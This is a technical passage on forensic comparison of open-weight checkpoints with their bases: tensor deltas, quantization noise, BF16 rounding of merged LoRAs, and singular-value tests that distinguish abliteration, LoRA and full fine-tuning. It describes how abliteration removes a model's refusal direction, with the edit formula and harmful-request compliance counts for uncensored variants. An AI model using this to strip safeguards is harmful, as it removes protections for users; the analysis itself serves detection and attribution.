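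Extra tensors also have to be matched to the right tensor in the base. Gemma 4 12B uses a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors (the embedding table) and to turn the final vector into a score for each token (the output matrix). The official file stores this matrix once, but the variant apostate also stores a byte-identical copy named lm_head.weight. The copy takes up 2.01 billion bytes (262,144 tokens × 3,840 numbers per token × 2 bytes per number), which accounts for the difference between apostate's 25.93 GB and the base's 23.92 GB. DreamFast gives the copy's size as 1.88 GB, which is the same amount in binary gigabytes. This tensor should be compared with the base's embedding table, which gives a delta of zero.

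### GGUF files and quantization noise

Many variants are available only as GGUF files, the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF can hold 16-bit weights, but most GGUF downloads are quantized. Quantization divides a tensor into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. In a simplified case, a block with a scale of 0.01 stores the weight 0.023 as 2. Reading it back gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, and the other 0.003 can't be recovered from the file.

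According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library converts GGUF weights to 32-bit numbers on loading. This makes subtraction possible but doesn't recover the precision lost in quantization. A GGUF file's name normally includes its encoding, but *gguf.md*, the format's specification, lets the program that writes the file choose the exact mixture of types, so each tensor's precision needs to be checked separately.

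The noise from quantization can be larger than the edit. The weights of the 4-bit Mistral-7B in the previous section had moved by about 6% of their length. In the ten abliterated variants of Gemma 4 12B, the changed tensors moved by an average of 0.8% to 3.5%, depending on the variant. No size threshold can find edits like these in a 4-bit file, though their low rank may still reveal them. Quantizing the base with the same program and settings as the variant works better, because unedited tensors should then come out identical.

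Bin Adil and Aamir point out that GGUF conversion also rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices in models of the Llama family. These models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers within each attention head. Hugging Face's code pairs each number with the one half a head away, while llama.cpp pairs neighbours, so the converter has to reorder the rows. In a head with four rows, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 3, 2, 4.

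A script that doesn't restore the row order subtracts unrelated rows from each other. The difference between two unrelated rows of equal length is about √2 (roughly 1.4) times as long as either row. If relative edit sizes are near 1.4 on all the query and key matrices but small everywhere else, that suggests a conversion mistake rather than heavy training.

### Subtracting and setting a threshold

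Most open-weight models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Converting BF16 to 32-bit is exact, so it adds no noise, and it prevents errors in later sums. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a sum of squares can stop growing long before it has included every weight.

If both files are BF16 and neither has been through a lossy conversion, the noise floor is zero, so any difference between them needs an explanation, however small. In the huihui variant of Gemma 4 12B, 12 of the 666 tensors differ from the base and the other 654 are identical.

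If a checkpoint has been converted, the most direct way to measure the noise floor is to run the unmodified base through the same conversion and subtract the original base from the result. If the conversion is unknown, sorting the tensors by relative edit size may show a wide gap between noise and edits. Relative size works better here than the plain Frobenius norm, which grows with the number of entries even when each entry changes by the same amount.

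### The 253 changed tensors of a Qwen3-4B variant

HauhauCS released an uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as a BF16 GGUF file. DreamFast converted it back to Hugging Face's usual format and compared it with the original. Featherless' *Qwen3 4B 2507 Instruct Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive Safetensor Benchmark* (2026) dates the converted copy to 13 April 2026.

The checkpoints differed in 253 tensors, or 63.6% of the total. About 50 of them, all attention output (o_proj) or feed-forward output (down_proj) matrices, had changed by roughly 2 to 3.5%. The other 203 differed only by noise, with a median relative change of 0.000000015. The smallest real edits are about a million times larger than the typical noise, and any threshold in that gap identifies the same edited tensors. DreamFast set the threshold at a norm of 0.001. Without a threshold, the average change over all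 253 tensors is 0.61%, which is not typical of either group.

DreamFast treats a count of 253 changed tensors as the sign of a LoRA. Each of the model's 36 layers has seven weight matrices, with four in attention and three in the feed-forward block. Merging a LoRA applied to all of these matrices and the embedding table would change 7 × 36 + 1 = 253 tensors.

However, the model has 253 matrices in total. Qwen3-4B has no separate output matrix, and its remaining tensors are vectors of normalisation factors, four per layer and one at the end. That makes 4 × 36 + 1 = 145 vectors, and 398 tensors in all. GGUF converters store vectors in 32-bit form, which leaves them unchanged, but store matrices in a smaller format. Conversion noise alone would therefore change the same number of tensors and leave the same 145 untouched.

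In some passages, DreamFast's report attributes the 203 tiny differences to noise from saving the GGUF file, and in others to LoRA adapters that stayed close to zero. The LoRA explanation requires an adapter on the embedding table, since the seven kinds of layer matrix account for only 252 matrices. Noise from saving the file would explain the difference in that table without any extra assumption.

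The size of the differences also fits a conversion through FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits than BF16 but a narrower range. The FP16 values nearest zero are 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, apart. BF16 weights of at least 2⁻¹⁷ (0.0000076) in magnitude are unchanged by the conversion, and smaller ones shift by up to 0.00000003. If a matrix's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about three in 10,000 are small enough to shift. The resulting relative edit size is about 0.000000017, very close to the observed median.

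HauhauCS's file was in BF16, so the FP16 step would have come before its export or during DreamFast's conversion. A since-fixed bug in llama.cpp's *gguf-py* can't account for these differences, because it set BF16 values to zero only when they were below about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude. The FP16 explanation is easy to test on the files. If it is right, only weights below 0.0000076 in magnitude differ in the 203 tensors, and their new values are whole multiples of 2⁻²⁴.

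Until someone runs that test, the count of 253 is not evidence of a LoRA. DreamFast also argues that the 50 real edits derive from another maker's variant, but bases that argument mainly on the edits' direction.

### How BF16 rounding erodes a merged LoRA

Rounding can also remove real edits. BF16 numbers form a grid whose spacing depends on the size of the weight w. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the spacing as

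step = 2^(e−7), where 2^e ≤ |w| < 2^(e+1)

and e is a whole number. The weights of a BF16 base already lie on this grid. Merging a LoRA adds its change to each weight and rounds the sum to the nearest grid point, so a change of less than half a step vanishes.

The weight 0.01953125, for instance, lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, where the step between stored values is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122. Adding 0.00005 leaves the weight unchanged because it is less than half a step (0.000061). Adding 0.00007 moves the weight by a whole step, 74% further than the LoRA specified. For a weight a tenth as large, the step is one-eighth the size, so the same change of 0.00005 is rounded to 0.000046. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives the general rule that any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight disappears.

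Two of the Gemma 4 12B variants are rank-2 LoRAs that Ilya626 made and merged into BF16 checkpoints. Their mean relative edit sizes are 0.00051 and 0.00086. Even at the larger size, a proportional change to the weight 0.01953125 would be about 0.000017, little more than a quarter of the half-step needed to change the stored value. DreamFast concludes that most weights rounded back to the base. Both sizes come from the merged files, so they measure the change left after rounding rather than the change the LoRAs had learned.

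All 211 tensors that each LoRA targeted still differ from the base, but the rank-2 structure survived only in part. A clean rank-2 delta has all its energy in two singular values, while here the top two together hold 63% for one LoRA and 77% for the other. DreamFast attributes the rest to scattered weights that changed by a whole step. Both shares are probably too high, because the percentages appear to cover only the largest 20 singular values out of thousands. The report assigns the remaining 37% and 23% to the 18 values after the top two.

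Because of this damage, DreamFast ran the published behavioural tests with the LoRAs as separate 32-bit adapters on the unmodified base. The LoRA with the larger edit complied with 318 of 400 harmful requests, the other with 95 and the base alone with 84. DreamFast expects the merged checkpoints to behave almost like the base but did not run the harmful-request test on them. The published compliance figures therefore don't describe the merged checkpoints.

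In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) had both the adapter and the merged model, so they could measure directly how much of the update was lost in merging. They merged a small LoRA into NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. Only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed, but each moved by at least one full rounding step, so the merged delta had 34% of the trained update's length. Its cosine with the trained update was about 0.26, so it pointed in a largely different direction. When they used NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, the merge lost 93% of the update's length, and the matrices in 4-bit format did not change at all. Larger updates are better preserved. During the BF16 training run, the share that would survive a merge rose from 7% at training step 5 to 38% at the end.

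The effect on behaviour varies. An ordinary LoRA that Sandha and colleagues trained for comparison lost most of its benchmark gains after merging. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 merged adapters with their unmerged versions and found that each pair gave the same answer to 92% to 99% of test prompts. Only three pairs met the preset standard of at least 99% agreement and nearly equal headline results. DreamFast's expectation about the two Gemma merges is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the merged files.

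DreamFast advises makers of such small LoRAs to merge in 32-bit precision and convert to BF16 when saving. That wouldn't prevent the loss described here, because converting to BF16 rounds the changes away. Publishing the adapter separately, or keeping the merged model in 32-bit form, would preserve them.

Full fine-tunes lose small changes in the same way. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) found that 47.9% of OLMo-2-1B's weights were bit-for-bit the same before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Shiromani then repeated the training twice with 32-bit weights and rounded the results to BF16, which left 47.8% and 47.9% unchanged. Scattered zeros in a delta therefore don't show that the maker chose which individual weights to edit.

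## Which tensors changed, and by how much

Once a noise floor is set, the comparison lists the edited tensors, which make up the variant's *footprint*. The list is easy to sort by layer and type because tensor names normally include both. For the huihui variant of Gemma 4 12B, Abliterlitics lists the attention output matrix (o_proj) and the feed-forward output matrix (down_proj) in each of layers 18 to 23, for a total of 12 tensors. *modeldelta* loads one tensor at a time, so the computer doesn't have to hold both models in memory.

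The list should also give each tensor's relative edit size, which is the length of the delta divided by the length of the base tensor. The 12 changed tensors in the huihui variant differ from the base by 2.2% on average.

### Why abliteration and fine-tuning reach different matrices

Abliteration is meant to keep a direction r out of the residual stream, so it usually edits o_proj and down_proj, the two matrices in each layer whose outputs are added to the stream. The query, key and value matrices (q_proj, k_proj and v_proj) and the other two feed-forward matrices (gate_proj and up_proj) take their input from the stream, and their results reach it only through o_proj or down_proj.

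The abliteration formula also predicts roughly how large the edit should be. The delta is −a r rᵀW, and its length is a‖rᵀW‖. If W writes about equally strongly in all d directions of the stream, then ‖rᵀW‖ is about ‖W‖/√d, which gives

relative edit size ≈ a / √d

Gemma 4 12B has d = 3,840, so removing one direction at full strength should change a matrix by about 1.6%. The averages for trevorjs (1.7%), prithiv (2.0%) and huihui (2.2%) are close to that. A larger value can mean the maker set the strength above 1 or removed several directions, or that the matrix writes more along r than along most directions. Removing a single direction would not easily explain a change of 20%.

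Full fine-tuning can change every matrix the model uses, because each one affects the error that training reduces. A LoRA changes only the matrices its maker lists as targets, but most makers use the same list. *v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30 layers*, an article that its publisher credits to the AI model Claude, gives the list that current Gemma 4 guides recommend: q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, o_proj, gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj. The example in the *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* for Unsloth, a widely used training library, also trains both the attention and the feed-forward matrices of the language layers. Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers, so this recipe changes 7 × 42 = 294 tensors.

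Multiplying the number of tensor types by the number of layers doesn't always give the right tensor count. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, five of the 30 layers reuse their keys as values and have no v_proj, so a LoRA that targets all four attention matrices attaches to 115 tensors instead of 120. The usual LoRA library gives no warning. Each layer also has 128 routed experts, whose matrices the Transformers library stores stacked together, so one changed tensor can contain edits to many matrices. Counting the matching tensors in the base's file is safer than calculating how many there should be.

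The general pattern has exceptions in both directions. The jwest33 variant of Gemma 4 12B is an abliteration, but it changed 329 tensors across all 48 layers, which is probably every weight matrix in the language model (7 × 48 = 336, minus 8 for the layers without a v_proj, plus 1 for the embedding table). A LoRA trained only on o_proj and down_proj changes the same tensors as a typical abliteration.

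### Six families among 23 variants

Abliterlitics compared 23 variants of Gemma 4 E4B, each with between 21 and 381 changed tensors. DreamFast sorted the variants into six families by the types of tensor that changed.

| Family | Variants | Changed tensors | Types changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | coder3101, heretic-std, heretic | 21, 28, 29 | o_proj |
| Attention and feed-forward output | heresy, mythos, treadon, wwt, nullpo, treadon-disin, treadon-combo, huihui, infinimind, trevorjs | 34 to 84 | o_proj, down_proj |
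| Mixed attention | abliterix | 89 | o_proj, q_proj, k_proj, down_proj |
| MLP (feed-forward) only | apostate | 152 | down_proj, gate_proj, up_proj, per_layer_input_gate |
| Full fine-tune | distill, claude-distill, deckard, deckard-expresso | 294 | the seven usual LoRA targets |
| Brute force | sdft, obliteratus, bendernina, physshell | 381 or 345 | 12 types |

Thirteen of the 23 variants changed only matrices that write to the residual stream. Apostate, the clearest exception, changed down_proj, gate_proj and up_proj in all 42 layers, plus 26 small gates that control an extra input to each layer, but no attention matrices. Of these, only the 42 down_proj matrices write to the stream through the usual route. The variant complied with 343 of 400 harmful requests, so an edit can remove much of a model's refusal without changing o_proj.

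The family names describe where the changes are and can mislead about method. DreamFast calls the 294-tensor group full fine-tunes, but according to Featherless' *Gemma-4-E4B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* (2026), the maker of claude-distill used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on a 4-bit copy of the base. DreamFast also writes that the brute-force variants are not abliterations, yet counts 16 true abliterations in the set. The first four families contain only 15 variants, so the 16 must include at least one brute-force variant.

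Footprints don't show what an edit was for, either. Treadon-disin changed 40 o_proj and down_proj matrices, as an abliteration would, but its maker was trying to remove the model's hedging rather than its refusals.

Heresy, mythos, treadon and wwt each have 34 changed tensors in 17 layers, but the layers differ between models. Heresy has 14 changed tensors in common with mythos (7 layers), 22 with wwt (11 layers) and 26 with treadon (13 layers). Two random selections of 17 layers out of 42 would share about seven (17²/42), so the overlap with mythos is no more than chance would produce. The first 14 layers are unchanged in heresy, wwt and treadon, and two random selections of 17 from the remaining 28 would share about ten. The overlap with wwt is therefore close to chance, and the overlap with treadon is modestly above it.

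### The same 294 tensors in four fine-tunes

Distill, claude-distill, deckard and deckard-expresso have identical footprints, although their makers trained them on different material: distill on the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, claude-distill on about 2,300 samples of Claude's reasoning, and the two deckard models on a private collection of datasets. The footprints match because anyone who follows the standard recipe on E4B changes the same 294 tensors. Matching footprints are therefore weak evidence of a connection between two fine-tunes.

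Deckard and deckard-expresso belong to one series, but the footprint doesn't distinguish them from the other two models. According to the model card *gemma 4 E4B it The DECKARD V3 Expresso HERETIC UNCENSORED Thinking*, deckard-expresso was abliterated with Heretic, then fine-tuned with Unsloth. Heretic usually edits o_proj and down_proj, which are among the seven matrices that the fine-tuning changed, so the earlier edit adds no other matrices to the list.

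The count of 294 is also higher than expected. E4B never uses the k_proj and v_proj matrices in its last 18 layers, so training should leave those 36 matrices unchanged and alter only 258 tensors. Unsloth describes a fault that could explain the difference. Common training settings turned off the cache that carries keys and values between layers, so the last 18 layers computed their own from the normally unused matrices. Training under those settings would change all 294 tensors. Small errors from saving the files could also have changed the 36 matrices. The relative sizes of their edits should help identify the cause. Either cause would suggest shared software rather than a shared maker.

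### The same 381 tensors in two unrelated edits

Sdft and obliteratus changed the same 381 tensors, and DreamFast lists them among "clusters of identical weights". Their weights can't be identical. The mean edit norm is 0.167 for sdft and 1.254 for obliteratus, 7.5 times as large, while two identical models would have the same delta from the base and so the same mean. (DreamFast doesn't define "edit norm" in this comparison, but the argument holds for any measure of the delta's size.)

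The two models were also made differently. According to Featherless' *gemma-4-E4B-it-SDFT_Heretic_RP* (2026), Ilya626 made sdft by fine-tuning an uncensored model for role-play. An AI agent made the other with an abliteration program, after fewer than ten prompts from a human, according to OBLITERATUS's *gemma-4-E4B-it-OBLITERATED*.

The architecture may explain why such different edits changed the same number of tensors. Gemma 4 E4B's language model has nine weight matrices in each of its 42 layers (the seven projections and two that handle the extra per-layer input) and three more outside the layers, for a total of 9 × 42 + 3 = 381. The other 338 tensors are vectors or single numbers. Sdft and obliteratus probably have in common only that every matrix differs from the base. A lossy conversion that leaves vectors unchanged would also change every matrix, and probably explains the 253 changed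 tensors in the Qwen3-4B variant.

The same count explains the other two members of the family. Bendernina and physshell are two of the seven variants whose missing key and value tensors DreamFast copied from the base. The 36 copied matrices have a delta of zero, leaving 381 − 36 = 345 changed matrices. OBLITERATUS reports that version 2 of its model lacked the same tensors and that version 3 restored them. This is only weak evidence of a link between the 345-tensor variants and version 2, because five variants from other families also lacked these tensors.

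### Why the mean is a poor summary

For obliteratus, bendernina and physshell, DreamFast reports a median edit norm near zero, a mean of about 1.2 and a 95th percentile of about 5. DreamFast concludes that most of the listed tensors did not change, but they must have changed slightly, because the list includes only changed tensors. If half of the tensors contribute almost nothing, the other half must average about 2.4, twice the overall mean.

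These figures may also help explain why OBLITERATUS states that the program modified 21 of the 42 layers, while Abliterlitics found changes in all 42. Editing all nine matrices in 21 layers would affect 189 tensors, slightly fewer than half of 381, so the median tensor would be one the program had not edited. Both reports can be correct if the remaining changes are conversion noise. Applying a noise floor or listing relative edit sizes by layer would test this.

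Two variants can have the same mean relative edit size even if their edits are distributed very differently. Suppose one variant changes 100 tensors of equal norm by 1% each, while another changes five of them by 20% and the other 95 by almost nothing. Both have a mean relative edit size of 1%. The first also has a median and maximum of 1%, while the second has a median near zero and a maximum of 20%. The five largest edits account for 5% of the total squared change in the first variant and nearly all of it in the second.

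Averaging only the changed tensors has a different problem, because a broad edit with many small changes gets a low mean. Among the ten abliterations of Gemma 4 12B, openyourmind has the smallest mean relative edit size (0.84%) but changes by far the most tensors (620). Heretic has the largest mean (3.5%) but changes only 16 tensors. Summing the relative edit sizes instead reverses the order of these two, giving about 5.2 for openyourmind and 0.56 for heretic.

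A useful summary gives the number of tensors above the noise floor, the median and maximum relative edit size among them, and the share of the total squared change that comes from the few largest edits. Breaking these figures down by tensor type and layer reveals groups of heavily edited matrices that the totals can hide. For a single number, the length of the whole edit vector divided by the length of the corresponding base weights is better than a mean of ratios, because near-zero edits don't dilute it the way they dilute a mean. In the example above, this number is 1% for the first variant and 4.5% for the second.

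### Ruling out methods, but not naming makers

A footprint is most useful for testing an account of how someone made a variant. Coder3101 differs from E4B only in the o_proj matrices of 21 layers. If its maker claimed to have trained it with the usual seven targets, that would be very hard to believe, because training would have had to leave every weight unchanged in 273 targeted matrices. BF16 rounding can erase many small updates, but it is unlikely to erase every update in hundreds of matrices with millions of weights each.

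The same reasoning is weaker for normalisation vectors. They have only a few thousand entries, and entries with large values need larger updates to survive rounding, so finding them unchanged doesn't rule out full fine-tuning. But if they have changed by more than conversion noise, a LoRA on the seven projections can't be the whole explanation. Openyourmind's edit to Gemma 4 12B changed the normalisation vectors, so neither such a LoRA nor an abliteration of only the writer matrices could have produced it alone.

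Several methods could usually have produced the same list of changed tensors. The coder3101 footprint could come from abliteration or from a LoRA that targets only o_proj. Abliteration programs that edit the same matrices can also work differently. *v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30 layers* describes a merged Gemma 4 model that someone had abliterated only in o_proj, in layers 14 to 26. The program had rewritten each matrix by numerical optimisation instead of subtracting one direction. That difference isn't visible in a list of changed tensors.

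Footprints are even weaker evidence of who made an edit, and neither a match nor a mismatch is enough to identify the maker. The same publishers changed different numbers of tensors on Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 4 12B, with coder3101 going from 21 to 86, huihui from 70 to 12, apostate from 152 to 60, and obliteratus from 381 to 144. Different makers also produced the same 294-tensor footprint by following a common recipe.

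## The singular values of a delta: telling abliteration, LoRA and full fine-tuning apart

Several methods could often have produced the same footprint. The *rank* of each delta, meaning the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, can narrow the choice. Removing one direction gives every edited matrix a delta of rank one. A LoRA's delta has at most the rank its maker chose. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and its deltas usually take hundreds of rank-one matrices to build.

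### The delta of a single-direction edit

Removing the unit direction r from a matrix W at strength a changes the matrix by

Δ = −a r (rᵀW)

This is one column, r, times one row, rᵀW, so it has rank one. Its singular value is the number left in front once both have length one. The column already does. The row has length ‖Wᵀr‖, because Wᵀr is the same list of numbers written as a column. Moving that length to the front gives

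Δ = a‖Wᵀr‖ × r × (−rᵀW / ‖Wᵀr‖)

The delta therefore has one non-zero singular value, a‖Wᵀr‖, and its left singular vector is r.

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), with r = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 1. Then rᵀW = (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (3, 2). The delta has rows (−1.8, −1.2) and (−2.4, −1.6). Both rows are multiples of (3, 2) and both columns are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), so the delta has rank one. Its squared entries add up to 13, so its only nonzero singular value is √13, or about 3.61.

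Someone who has both files but knows nothing about the edit can recover its direction and strength. The SVD of the delta gives the singular value 3.61 and the direction (0.6, 0.8) or its negative, since flipping the signs of both singular vectors leaves their product unchanged. Multiplying the base matrix by that direction gives a row of length 3.61, and dividing the singular value by that length gives the strength, 1. At half strength, the singular value would have been 1.80 and the result 0.5.

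The direction r appears on the left because o_proj and down_proj have one row per residual-stream coordinate. An embedding table has one row per token and one column per coordinate, so the same edit would put r on the right.

### Several directions, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Removing k directions adds up k pieces of the same form:

Δ = −(a₁r₁r₁ᵀ + … + aₖrₖrₖᵀ) W

Every column of this delta is a linear combination of r₁ to rₖ, so its rank is at most k. This limit applies to each matrix separately, so an edit that uses a different direction in each of 40 layers still produces a rank-one delta in every matrix. When k is greater than one, the left singular vectors span the same space as the removed directions but generally don't match them, because an SVD always returns perpendicular vectors.

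The same reasoning applies to a merged LoRA of rank k. Its delta is a multiple of BA, where B has k columns, so every column of the delta is a linear combination of those k columns. The scaling factor changes the delta's size but not its rank.

Full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the delta to a low rank. Each token in the training data contributes a rank-one piece to a matrix's gradient, and a single batch can contain thousands of tokens. Adam then rescales every entry of the gradient separately, which breaks up any remaining low-rank structure. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fully fine-tuned two models and found that the deltas used about 385 directions for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B.

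Their measure, the participation ratio, is normally defined as 1 / Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is piece i's share of the sum of the squared singular values. If 385 pieces are equally strong, the ratio is 385. A ratio of 385 also means that the strongest piece's share is at most 1/√385, or about 5%, because p₁² can't exceed the sum of all the squared shares. In a single-direction edit, one piece has a 100% share, so it is very easy to tell apart from an edit with a ratio of 385. LoRAs fall in between, and one of very high rank can resemble full fine-tuning.

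### What rescaling the rows adds

Some abliteration programs restore each row of the edited matrix to its original length. If D is the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors, the new matrix is D(W − a r rᵀW), and the delta becomes

Δ = −a (Dr)(rᵀW) + (D − I)W

The first term still has rank one. The second multiplies each row of W by a small number and usually has full rank, so the delta does too.

In the worked example, rescaling changes the edited rows from (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6) to (−1.58, 1.58) and (2.24, −2.24). The new delta has two non-zero singular values, about 3.59 and 2.24, and the larger accounts for only 72% of the sum of their squares.

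In a real matrix the effect is tiny if r is spread over many coordinates. Suppose the rows of W are perpendicular and all have length L, and a = 1. Removing r shortens row i to L√(1 − rᵢ²), where rᵢ is the i-th entry of r, so restoring the row's length multiplies it by about 1 + rᵢ²/2. If r is spread evenly over d coordinates, then rᵢ² = 1/d and the second term has length of about L/(2√d). The main piece has length of about L, so the second term's squared length is about 1/(4d) of the main piece's. For d = 3,840, that is 0.0065%.

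Real rows are not exactly perpendicular. Chance overlap between random rows with n entries adds roughly another 1/n, for a total of about 0.03% if n is also 3,840. The remainder matters only if r is concentrated in a few coordinates. If one coordinate held half of r's squared length, the remainder would make up as much as about 8% of the delta's squared length.

Published measurements fit this estimate. The maker of the trevorjs variant of Gemma 4 12B restored the row lengths, and Abliterlitics still measured a clean rank of one across its 66 changed tensors. Heretic, the one-command uncensoring program, can also restore row lengths, but it stores the change as an adapter of fixed rank and keeps only the strongest components of the rescaled delta, up to that rank. Such an edit has the same limit on its rank as an ordinary LoRA.

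### Top-1 energy, effective rank and their relatives

Exact rank is a poor measurement on real files, because rounding to BF16 gives almost every delta full rank. Two summary numbers are more useful. *Top-1 energy* is the share of the squared singular values that belongs to the largest:

top-1 energy = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

*Effective rank* is the smallest number of singular values that together account for at least 90% of that total. The small fine-tuning delta from the opening example, with singular values 5 and 2.5, has a top-1 energy of 80% and an effective rank of 2.

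Researchers use the term "effective rank" for other quantities too. Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank* defines it as exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares. The *stable rank*, another common measure, is the reciprocal of top-1 energy. These measures give different values for the same delta:

| Measure | Singular values 5 and 2.5 | 100 equal singular values |
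|---|---|---|
| Top-1 energy | 80% | 1% |
| Effective rank (90% of energy) | 2 | 90 |
| Effective rank (entropy) | 1.65 | 100 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 100 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 100 |

The 90% count leaves out a faint tail, however many pieces it contains. It can also change sharply with a small change in top-1 energy. A delta with a top-1 energy of 91% has an effective rank of 1, but at 89%, with the remainder spread over thousands of pieces, the effective rank could be in the hundreds. It's best to report both top-1 energy and effective rank.

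### Ten variants of Gemma 4 12B

Abliterlitics computed both measures for ten abliterated variants of Gemma 4 12B and averaged them over the changed tensors. The last column shows a related measure, "lowrank-cap", which Abliterlitics defines as the share of a delta's energy that a rank-one reconstruction can capture.

| Variant | Changed tensors | Effective rank | Top-1 energy (%) | Lowrank-cap (%) |
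|---|---|---|---|---|
| huihui | 12 | 1.0 | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| heretic | 16 | 1.0 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| prithiv | 56 | 1.0 | 100.2 | 100.3 |
| abliterix | 58 | 1.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| apostate | 60 | 10.5 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| trevorjs | 66 | 1.0 | 100.1 | 100.2 |
| coder3101 | 86 | 8.7 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| obliteratus | 144 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 94.5 |
| jwest33 | 329 | 5.4 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| openyourmind | 620 | 10.6 | 60.1 | 27.6 |

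Five variants have an effective rank of 1.0, which matches the formula for a single-direction edit. They differ from the base in between 12 and 66 tensors, so an edit's rank doesn't determine how many tensors it changes. Jwest33 differs in 329 tensors, and in most of them one singular value still dominates.

Coder3101 changed 86 tensors, and the averages in the table are consistent with two different kinds of edit. The changes to 43 tensors could have rank one while the other 43 have an effective rank of about 16 and a top-1 energy of about 15%, or all 86 could be moderately diffuse. A breakdown by tensor would distinguish the two cases.

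The effective ranks also seem to be capped at about 20, the maximum Abliterlitics reports for the two merged LoRAs in the same comparison. If the toolkit computes only the 20 largest singular values, a matrix whose change was spread over 400 directions would get an effective rank of 20, and the higher averages in the table would be lower bounds.

### Shares above 100% and two measures that should match

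Three of the variants have a top-1 energy slightly above 100%, which is impossible for a share of a total. Abliterlitics attributes the excess to numerical noise and advises readers to treat these values as 100%. That is reasonable, but the excess also means that the toolkit calculated the largest singular value and the total separately. Errors of half a point are evidently possible, so the difference between abliterix's 98.7% and huihui's 100.5% may mean little.

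A more serious problem is that the last two columns should be identical but aren't. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-one reconstruction of a matrix is the largest term of its SVD, so the share of energy it captures is σ₁² / Σσᵢ², which is top-1 energy. For seven of the variants, the columns differ by less than four percentage points. Apostate's differ by 4.5, but the values are 18.9% and 94.5% for obliteratus, and 60.1% and 27.6% for openyourmind.

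For obliteratus, the lower value, 18.9%, is more believable. A matrix with 94.5% of its energy in one piece has an effective rank of 1, while the average for this variant is 8.2. The higher value may come from a reconstruction that used several pieces. The report labels the same column "rank-2 energy" for the merged LoRAs, so the number of pieces evidently varies. Because 94.5 is exactly five times 18.9, the higher value may be the total for five equally strong pieces, although those would give an effective rank of 5, not 8.2. Computing the singular values of a few obliteratus tensors would show which value is right.

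A likely explanation for openyourmind's figures is that this variant also changed normalisation vectors. The delta of a vector is a single column of numbers, so its top-1 energy is 100% and its effective rank is 1 whatever the maker did. The averages for openyourmind cover 614 tensors, and Gemma 4 12B's language model has only about 329 matrices, so at least 285 or so of those tensors must be vectors or single numbers. Extra pieces can't explain the figures, because a reconstruction with more pieces never captures less energy.

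Removing the vectors' 285 automatic scores of 100% from the average leaves (614 × 60.1 − 285 × 100) / 329, or about 25.5%, for the matrices. That is close to the 27.6% in the other column, which may have excluded the vectors. The same correction raises the effective rank from 10.6 to about 19, nearly the ceiling. The changes to Openyourmind's matrices are then spread across far more directions than the uncorrected averages indicate. They look more like the result of full fine-tuning than of an edit to a few directions, though the model's maker hasn't disclosed the method.

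### The spectrum of the whole matrix

Some methods for finding a base use the singular values of the complete weight matrix, W. It is hard to tell from these values how someone made a variant, because a small edit barely changes them. No singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of the delta. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its official chat version and found that the singular values of a query matrix from a middle layer were nearly the same in both models. The singular directions had rotated, especially the weaker ones.

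Rotation can give some information about the training. Chen and colleagues scored how well a variant's 256 leading directions matched those of its base on a scale from 0 to 1, using only the worst-matched directions and layers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a small instruction dataset and 0.889 after fine-tuning on all of it. They also trained one model on the same data with three methods. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rotated the query matrices most noticeably, while RAFT, which fine-tunes on a model's own best-rated answers, had more effect on the feed-forward matrices. Direct preference optimisation caused little rotation anywhere. This comparison used only one base model, so it is too little evidence to identify the method used to train an unknown file.

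Abliteration has a distinctive effect on the singular values of the whole matrix W. The exact edit can't increase any of them at a strength a between 0 and 2, because multiplying by I − a r rᵀ never makes a vector longer. At strength 1, the edited matrix's output has no component along r, so one singular value falls to zero and its left singular vector is r. In the worked example, the singular values drop from 3.62 and 1.38 to 1.41 and 0.

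A full-strength edit might therefore be detectable without the base, because several writer matrices would have a nearly zero singular value with the same left singular vector. This wouldn't work for edits at other strengths, or for matrices with fewer columns than rows, which always have such zeros. Rescaling the rows would also partly undo the zero.

### Intruder dimensions in LoRA models

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for traces of LoRA in the whole fine-tuned matrix. They took its ten strongest singular vectors and computed the cosine of each with every singular vector of the base matrix. They called a vector an *intruder dimension* if its highest cosine was below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can still lie within the space that the base's vectors span, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine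 of only 1/64 with each of them.

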